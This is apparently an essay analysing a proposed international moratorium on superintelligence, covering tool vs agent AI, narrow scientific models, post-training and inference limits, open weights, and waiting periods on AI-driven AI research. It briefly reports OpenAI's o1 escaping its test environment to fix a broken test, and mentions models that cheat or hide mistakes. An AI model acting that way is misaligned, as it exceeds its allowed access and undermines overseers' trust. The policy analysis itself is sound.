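People hoped for a powerful AI that only gives advice long before chatbots existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it.

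In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave the action out. He thought even a very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

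Today's chatbots partly support Karnofsky's argument. A language model writes a command as text, and a separate program controls whether it runs. Without that program, the model can only give advice. But the program can be a few dozen lines long, and anyone with access to the model can write one. Readers raised this objection in 2012. Karnofsky said the world would need security measures to stop people from building agents to get ahead of their rivals. A moratorium that exempted tools would need such measures against everyone who could run or rent a capable model.

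*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect constant pressure on any such exemption. The first is speed. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which a person spends checking the work. If an AI does the other nine hours' work a hundred times faster, the job still takes about 65 minutes, nearly all of it checking. If the AI also does the checking at that speed, the job takes six minutes. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

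Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiments to run should learn more than one that only takes what it is given. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting helps. DeepSeek's R1 is decent evidence for Gwern's argument. It only produced text, but reinforcement learning on its own attempts taught it to reason at greater length and made it far better at mathematics.

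*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This suggests that leaving out the step that carries out actions may not be enough to keep a model a tool, although it is only one incident, and a model can be persistent at a task without having goals of its own.

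Gwern's economic argument is about what people do when they are free to choose. Governments often forbid profitable activities, and Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents. But the economic pressure to adopt them would remain, so the regulation would work only as long as someone enforced it.

### Services and scientists

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. One of these services would be developing new ones. His main example was a translation system, which might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but would use it only to translate a text and then stop. He saw little to gain from adding an agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

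Drexler correctly predicted that companies would sell AI as a service and mostly keep development separate from use. He was less accurate about how the industry would be structured, since it came to depend on a few general models that each do thousands of tasks. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate experts for V4 and then combined their skills in one model.

Drexler's argument also implies that an exemption for limited tasks would leave a gap, because improving AI can be a limited task. He cites work from 2017 in which researchers used reinforcement learning to search for better neural network designs and training algorithms. Those systems were narrow, and he expected services like them to speed up AI research more and more, without any self-improving agent. An exemption for narrow systems would therefore have to exclude those built to improve general AI, or the moratorium would permit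 some of the research it was meant to slow down.

Bengio, one of the Statement's signatories, has tried to design a tool that would be harder to turn into an agent. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would estimate their own uncertainty. The system would have no goals and would be designed to describe the world rather than to please anyone. Scientists could use it in research, and companies could use it to supervise agents by estimating how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

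Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out the code that acts, whereas Bengio wants to train a model that has no goals to act on. This would be an improvement if it worked. Current chatbots learn by imitating people, who have goals, and then from rewards for completing tasks, so they are poor examples of the model Bengio has in mind. But a user could still ask Bengio's Scientist AI which command would be most likely to break into a bank, run the command, report the result and ask again. The user and the model together would then be pursuing the user's goal, even though the model had none of its own.

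A regulator would find it awkward to exempt a Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system meant to have no goals of its own. One good enough to supervise frontier agents would probably have to be very capable and general, so training it might take as much computing as training a forbidden model. Inspectors could count the operations and read the training code, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a finished model has goals. Scientist AI might deserve a specific exception as safety research, under close supervision, but a general exemption for "non-agentic" AI would be too easy to abuse.

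### Narrow models with large training runs

Case B closely resembles a real model. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, which designs proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion weights, and the company trained it on about 1.8 trillion tokens, using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives

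6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both would exceed MIRI's training limit. The table compares them with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and with phi-4, a fairly small general model from Microsoft.

| Model | What it does | Training compute | Under MIRI's limits, without an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free to train |
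| phi-4 | Writes text and code | About 8 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Evo 2 | Analyses and writes DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training AlphaFold 2, which earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, would not have required permission. Most narrow scientific models are probably small enough for the limits to allow them. But among the largest projects, the limits can forbid a narrow model while letting developers seek permission for a more general one. Microsoft could apply to train phi-4, a language model that beat GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, but EvolutionaryScale could not train ESM3, a protein model that doesn't write text.

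The MIRI draft exempts activities that the coalition considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, an exception might mean that inspectors approve a run unless they find a reason to object. The research rules are also meant to be narrow. They allow and encourage work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

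That condition will sometimes be hard to apply. ESM3 is a transformer, like the models behind chatbots, so a laboratory that found a way to train protein models with half the computing might be able to train chatbots with half the computing too. The sensible solution is to let the laboratory train any protein model with approved methods, but require separate permission to develop or publish better methods. This would slow down some good science, which is a real drawback of the research restrictions.

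Companies would also have a strong incentive to call their models narrow. A translation company could argue, following Drexler, that its system needs to learn from all the text in the world because translation benefits from broad knowledge. Even if that is true, the result would still be a general language model. The start-up's contract model in case C also does one job, but it began as a general model and probably keeps most of its old abilities. An exemption based on purpose would cover both models. Basing the exemption on what a model learned from and what it can produce would exclude them and be easier to check, since amino acid sequences look nothing like web pages and computer code, and inspectors under the MIRI draft would already have access to the data.

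Narrow models can still be dangerous. In 2025 researchers used versions of the biological model Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, and the Arc Institute had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, but a less careful developer could include them. A biological model that is exempt from a moratorium on general AI should therefore still be subject to rules about biology.

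### General models that do specialist work

General models are starting to do specialist work, so work does not divide cleanly between them and narrow models. A general model that can reason about chemistry, write code and run specialised programs can do part of a protein designer's work.

If existing general models can already do some of the work of a new protein model, science would lose less from a moratorium than a list of forbidden training runs suggests. But this ability weakens the claim that narrow tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI, because a general model can do work that would otherwise require a specialist to operate several programs. People who want new medicines now have a reason to want better general models as well.

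The overlap also makes it harder to contain biological risks. The revoked US order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a general model that had learned biology from ordinary text could do similar work without qualifying for the lower threshold. A regulator would have to test general models for dangerous biological abilities too, along with some combinations of systems, because a general agent that can operate a permitted protein model may be able to do things that neither could do alone. Aguirre favours systems built from several limited parts because people can inspect how the parts work together, but that advantage disappears if a company puts an autonomous agent in charge of them.

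### Deciding case B

The laboratory in case B should be allowed to train its protein model. The model would learn only from protein sequences, could not write text or code, and would not help anyone design a better chatbot. It isn't general-purpose by the EU's definition, and it has only one of Aguirre's three properties. It exceeds MIRI's limit by 2%, which is a reason to inspect the project, but inspectors would find little cause for concern about superintelligence.

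The permission should require the laboratory to declare the run in advance, let inspectors confirm what is in the data, and use training methods the regulator has already approved. Biosecurity specialists would decide whether the laboratory had to leave dangerous viruses and toxins out of the data, and whether it could publish the weights. Their decision would depend on what the model could help someone make, so a smaller protein model might need the same review.

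The permission would cover only the model the laboratory described. If the laboratory later trained the model on scientific papers so that biologists could instruct it in English, the laboratory would have to apply again, because the new version might be able to do much more than design proteins.

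## When changing an existing model counts as building a new one

The laboratory in case B would need new permission to teach its protein model English because the result would be a different kind of system. Changes to a general-purpose model are harder to judge, since they mostly make it better at things it could already do. A moratorium that froze every existing model would prevent companies from correcting faults, but one that let them change existing models freely would allow them to build much stronger ones under the old names.

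### What a finished model can still gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many kinds of improvement in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a model's training compute would have to increase to match the improved model's performance without the improvement. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests it then beat GPT-3, which had taken more than 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

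| Change | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that plans and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
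| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and his co-authors made these rough estimates from other researchers' published results. Most of the gains are also narrow. Training on human feedback was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests, whereas more pretraining tends to help with almost everything.

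Companies have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major recent gains in capability to the extra compute spent on it. The clearest public case is Composer 2.5, a model from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company built the model on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and started from the same version of Kimi it had used for the previous model, Composer 2. Cursor says 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and first on a set of hard programming tasks.

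A weak base model may limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that split fixed training budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In larger models, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would be right, and more pretraining could raise it further. But 20 million weights is tiny next to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, and customers care more about whether the first attempt is right than whether one of 16 is.

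Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is a cheap way to catch up. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that distilling American models gives Chinese companies about six and a half months of progress, half of the 13-month lead that American companies should get from their larger supply of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. However, a coding agent's actions remain visible because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine. A model that only imitates another shouldn't end up much stronger than the original, so distillation mainly spreads existing capability. It becomes a way around a moratorium when a company distils a strong model and then applies reinforcement learning to the resulting model.

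Companies can also merge models by averaging the weights of two or more versions that learned different skills. The gain depends on what the versions had learned. Merging takes little compute: averaging two versions of V3 requires about 1.3 × 10¹² operations, as many as generating 18 tokens. Merging would stay below a compute limit unless the law also counted the compute used to train each of the merged versions.

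### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of each general-purpose model, so the EU has had to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for others.

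Suppose the start-up in case C uses DeepSeek-V3. The limit is then a third of V3's training compute, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up uses just under 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of V3's training compute, so it is not a provider. To reach the limit, it would have to train on nearly 5 trillion tokens of contracts instead of 45 billion.

Composer 2.5 is far over the limit. If Cursor supplied 85% of the compute and the original Kimi model accounts for the other 15%, the modification used

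85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7 times

as much as the original training, or 17 times the limit. Cursor would be the provider of a new model, assuming that it counts compute in the same way as the Commission.

The consequences would be fairly mild. A new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the safety duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the limit as high and says the Commission expects modifiers to cross it only in exceptional circumstances. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

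A moratorium couldn't simply copy this rule, because the rule applies only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. If Moonshot had done Cursor's training itself, the result would still count as Kimi K2.5. This makes sense under the AI Act, since the original developer already has duties that last for the model's whole life. It must also keep counting compute and notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP. But if a moratorium exempted existing models and used this definition, each developer could keep improving its exempt model indefinitely.

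The size of the permitted change also grows with the original model. An outsider could spend 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute of V3's entire pretraining, on modifying a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, without becoming a provider. The European Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and because the Commission didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models. Under a moratorium, a relative limit would give the most freedom to people modifying the strongest models.

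How companies count compute also matters. For models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. Suppose a company has a model write ten solutions to each problem and trains it on the best one. For each token kept, training takes about 6 operations per active weight, and writing all ten solutions takes about 20. The company could report only 6 of these 26 operations. For models with systemic risk, the Commission requires companies to include the compute used to write the solutions, even those they discard, unless the resulting data is public. A moratorium should use this wider count for all models. It would also need its own rule for distillation, because the Commission lets companies leave out the compute that trained the teacher model.

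### The limit in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids the first two of these problems. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whoever does it and whatever they call it, and caps it at 10²³ FLOP. So a company can't resume pretraining an old model under the higher limit for new ones. For V3, the cap equals 3% of the original pretraining compute, or about 450 billion tokens. A model with ten times as many active weights could be trained on only about 45 billion tokens, so the cap restricts the largest models most.

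Even so, it might be too loose for reinforcement learning. In the run that made R1's experimental predecessor so much better at contest mathematics, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, and each token took two operations per active weight to write and six to learn from, the whole run used

(5.3 × 10⁶) × 10⁴ × 8 × (37 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about a sixth of MIRI's cap. The run would have needed the inspectors' approval, which they could have refused, but if its attempts had averaged under about 6,400 tokens, it wouldn't have needed approval at all. In that case, one of the largest published jumps in a model's mathematical ability would have been in the same category as a start-up fine-tuning a model on contracts.

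The chip records separate the two much better. The R1 run took 101,000 chip-hours, and the start-up's would take about 8,000. Reinforcement learning does fewer operations per hour because so much of it is inference. Epoch AI assumes that it gets 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. If a law counted the operations the chips could have done during a run, the R1 run would come to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well over the cap, and the start-up's to 2.9 × 10²². This rule would come closer to catching the training that matters, though it would be unfair to small companies with inefficient software, and the limits would need adjusting so that ordinary fine-tuning didn't require approval.

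The draft doesn't restrict changes that leave a model's weights as they are. Its list of methods used to create frontier models explicitly excludes prompting, so the ban on research into better training wouldn't stop anyone from writing better instructions. Agent software seems to fall outside the list for the same reason. MIRI's position is understandable, because banning these changes would affect almost everyone who uses AI seriously. But the draft therefore leaves a large source of improvement unrestricted, as OpenAI showed in September 2026.

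### Ten thousand copies of one model

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. OpenAI had different groups try different approaches, then passed on their most useful ideas. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agent started. If all 10,000 worked the whole time, one agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century.

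The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but a model the size of V3 would use 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to write that many, or 0.3% of the compute used in V3's pretraining. The real figure is probably much higher, because the model is probably larger and the agents also had to read. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported solving ten lesser problems for under $2,000 each, though Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many attempts had failed.

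Simple probability explains part of why spending more on inference works. If one attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and ten thousand make success almost certain. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in most fields. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts won't help. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a similar distinction. For tasks that a model can already solve, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can also make a model able to solve tasks that no amount of inference could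 solve before.

OpenAI's 10,000 agents did something that nobody had managed before, and a regulator who tested a single copy for an hour would have had little idea that they could. Someone could therefore argue that they amounted to a new and more capable system. But their collaboration created nothing permanent, and the extra ability lasted only as long as OpenAI paid for it. It would also be hard to choose a number of copies at which use becomes development, since a bank might run 10,000 copies of a model to answer customers, with no more ability than one copy has.

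OpenAI's result also came from a model that changed during the project. OpenAI had begun training the model on August 28 and was still training it when the project started four days later. When a better version became available, OpenAI moved the agents to it. A moratorium that began on September 1 would have stopped that upgrade but not the agents, and OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the earlier version could have finished the proof.

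Running many copies of a fixed model should count as use, at least when they aren't working on AI research. Governments could still ask companies to report any single project that uses more than, say, $1 million of inference, which would affect very few customers. Regulators should also test a model with good agent software and a generous budget before deciding it is safe to leave in use. MIRI accepts that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Its draft assumes governments can stop development before that point, because checking what an existing model is used for is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

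### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, withdraw it, or refuse to fine-tune it for a customer. Moonshot can do none of this with copies of Kimi K2.5 that other people have downloaded. It may not want to, since a company that publishes a model's weights usually hopes that others will build on them. Moonshot congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

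Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement, but it hadn't told the public where its model came from. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the model's origin became public only after Kimi employees examined the model, and that a Cursor co-founder called the omission a mistake. A company breaking a moratorium would presumably try harder to hide its model's origin.

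The duty to obey the limit therefore has to fall on whoever changes the model. That can work for a modification as large as Cursor's, which needs many chips in one place, but it works poorly for small ones. The R1 run would take about nine months on 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. A model of V3's size would be hard to fit on 16 chips during training, so a violator would probably choose a smaller one, but smaller models keep getting better.

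Once a moratorium begins, governments can do little about weights that are already public, so the last models released before it matter a great deal. Davidson and his co-authors suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by adding protections while a model is still somewhat below the level they consider dangerous, because others will find ways to improve it. The buffer should be much larger for a downloadable model, because users can remove the safeguards from their copies and keep improving those copies for years. Before publishing weights, a developer should have to test how capable the model becomes with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and good tools. A moratorium should also stop developers from publishing the weights of closed models near the frontier. Users could still use those models through the developers' servers, as they do now.

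### Deciding cases C and D

The start-up in case C should be allowed to fine-tune its contract model without asking for permission. The fine-tuning uses only 0.3% of the compute that went into a model like V3, and teaching the model to imitate legal documents is unlikely to make it much better at anything else. The start-up should keep a record of the fine-tuning. If another company later trains the same copy further, it should have to add the start-up's compute to its own. Otherwise, a series of small companies could together do more training than any one of them is allowed to do.

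The permission should depend on the kind of training as well as its size. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or general reasoning should need approval even at the start-up's scale, because the R1 run shows how much capability it can add with so little compute. The other start-up, which trains the model to write AI research code, should need approval too. An inspector could easily tell the two companies apart by their training data and scoring rules, but not by their electricity bills. Since nobody could inspect every small run, the law would have to rely partly on companies declaring their purpose and on penalties for lying about it.

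The company in case D is building a new model and should have to stop. Its reinforcement learning uses 300 times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. That much compute would cost about $48 million at the speed and prices DeepSeek reported for pretraining, and reinforcement learning would probably cost around twice that. A company is unlikely to spend this amount unless it expects a much better model. The age of the base model is a weak defence, because OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss.

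If the company had trained the base model itself, the European rule would wrongly treat the result as the same model. Once the model's total training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it could go on training. The moratorium should count all training after the start date, by anyone, and treat the result as a new model once the total passes a fixed limit. Below that limit, the company could still apply for permission to correct faults in its old model or teach it about recent events.

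## Limiting the use of AI to build its successors

The company in case D has to train its old model for weeks, which an inspector could notice, whereas the company in case E doesn't change its model at all. Its 1,000 agents run on a model the company already sells, perhaps the same one that drafts the hospital's letters in case A. They spend the night reading results, writing code and proposing experiments, and by morning the company may know how to build a better model.

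This is a small part of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then help build theirs. It is awkward for a moratorium because using one model and developing the next are the same act. Limits on computing and capability don't help much, since the agents use very little computing and their model isn't new.

### What models already do in AI research

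AI companies have used models this way for years, mostly for dull work. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei gives the examples of making calculations on chips more efficient and writing code that filters data. A data filter is a program that selects the web pages worth training on. If a model writes a better filter, its successor learns more from the same amount of computing, even though the first model wrote only a short piece of code.

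Models now do a much larger share of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

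Anthropic also has a test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anyone with the code can check the result by timing it. But the result doesn't mean Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from those.

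Models have also improved at deciding what to work on. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

A law forbidding all use of AI to build its successors would be extremely broad. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop, defines the automation of AI research as any use of AI that accelerates progress in it. The definition is reasonable for studying the subject, but a ban based on it would cover a researcher who asked a chatbot to tidy up her notes. CSET also found that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, so a rule that applied only after release would start too late.

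The speedup in research is harder to estimate. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers Anthropic's fourfold estimate very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

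By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if they were right, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five spent on staff work and five on waiting for experiments to run. If the staff become 12 times as fast, the project still takes 5.4 weeks, so it goes less than twice as fast.

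### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had better evidence than polls. Four of its researchers studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. In the excerpts Mowshowitz quotes, they list their evidence, which includes scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of how efficient the company's methods had become, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, although the most sensitive topics were off limits.

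METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's internal capability index, rose before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though its researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

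METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It gave little weight to the staff polls, which were informal and answered without much thought. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion either.

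Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback but thought the company had made the right decision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

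METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it has criticised the company. In a second report, it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

There are also good reasons to doubt that everything doubles when Anthropic's index does. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, summarises METR's own caveats, including the possibility that only tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading have sped up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. He finds that the gap is growing.

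The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a new training method can nearly double the speed of progress without AI doing much of the research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

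Some sceptics point instead to Anthropic's spending on computing, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, adds in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that METR ruled out only training compute. Agents that write code and analyse experiments use inference compute, which every leading company has increased enormously. This makes the acceleration look more expensive, and perhaps harder to sustain. But much of that inference is AI doing AI research, the activity a rule would have to limit.

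People still direct most of the work of building new AI models. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A law that only banned models from building their successors on their own would therefore have stopped very little of this research, even as Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI did all of it.

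### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, while METR was still at work. He wrote that RSI was "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic", in an essay described by Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinate with companies in other democracies, and finally join a global effort. A speed limit on RSI was one possible subject for the global talks.

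The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's argument that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He did not want companies to stop training.

In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed the speed limit as part of US law. He argued that RSI is a spectrum, not something that either happens or doesn't. The data filters and efficient chip code of the past few years are at one end. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", models would build their successors, and those would build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two ends.

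He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer.

Amodei's rule avoids the hardest part of the problem, deciding how much help from AI is too much, because a model could do any amount of research on its successors once it was old enough. A regulator would need to know when the company had finished training the model and what it had used the model for since. Both are matters of fact, though the second may be hard to establish.

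Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and has to wait 60 days before using it to build the next one. The company can test the new model immediately. Because the proposal restricts only that one use, the company can presumably also sell the model and have it look for security flaws. It can keep developing the next model with help from its previous model, but until April 30 it can't let the new model write code, produce training data or design experiments for that project. If testers find during the wait that the new model cheats or hides mistakes, the company can correct it before it influences its successor.

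The cost to the company is less than 60 days. Suppose that the new model would let researchers work s times as fast as they can with the old one. In a waiting period of w days, they do w days' work at the old speed. With the new model, that work would have taken w ÷ s days, so the company loses

w × (1 − 1 ÷ s) days.

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 75-day wait sets the company back 15 days, and if it makes research twice as fast, about 38 days. The rule therefore delays research little while models help only modestly, and more as they take over the work. This is an advantage over a fixed delay, because legislators don't have to agree beforehand how quickly RSI will arrive.

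Anthropic is trying a much weaker version on itself. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier", the company won't use that model for research on later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period over time.

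Anthropic deserves credit for not asking its rivals to wait first, since it said earlier in the year that it would slow down or pause only if they verifiably did the same. But 14 days is much less than 60, and the company can end the trial at any time.

### Which models would have to wait

Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", while Anthropic's trial applies to any model that advances the frontier. The difference could matter because companies often improve their models in small steps. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If each was only slightly better than the one before, a company could argue that none was significantly better and so none had to wait.

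A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed a full waiting period. Suppose "significantly" means three points on a capability index, a model scoring 170 has completed its wait, and the company then trains models scoring 172, 174 and 176. Each is only two points above its predecessor, but the second and third are four and six points above 170, so both would have to wait.

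Measurement error makes even this version unreliable. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro was almost seven points wide, more than twice the three-point step in the example. A simpler rule would delay every new version of a frontier model, however small the improvement. Minor corrections would also be delayed, but that seems tolerable because researchers could keep using the previous version.

The law would also have to say when the waiting period begins. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, ran on a model that was still in training. If the waiting period began only when training ended, and the law did not restrict use before then, a company could use unfinished versions for research and never declare the model complete. Each saved version should therefore have its own waiting period, beginning on the day the company saves it.

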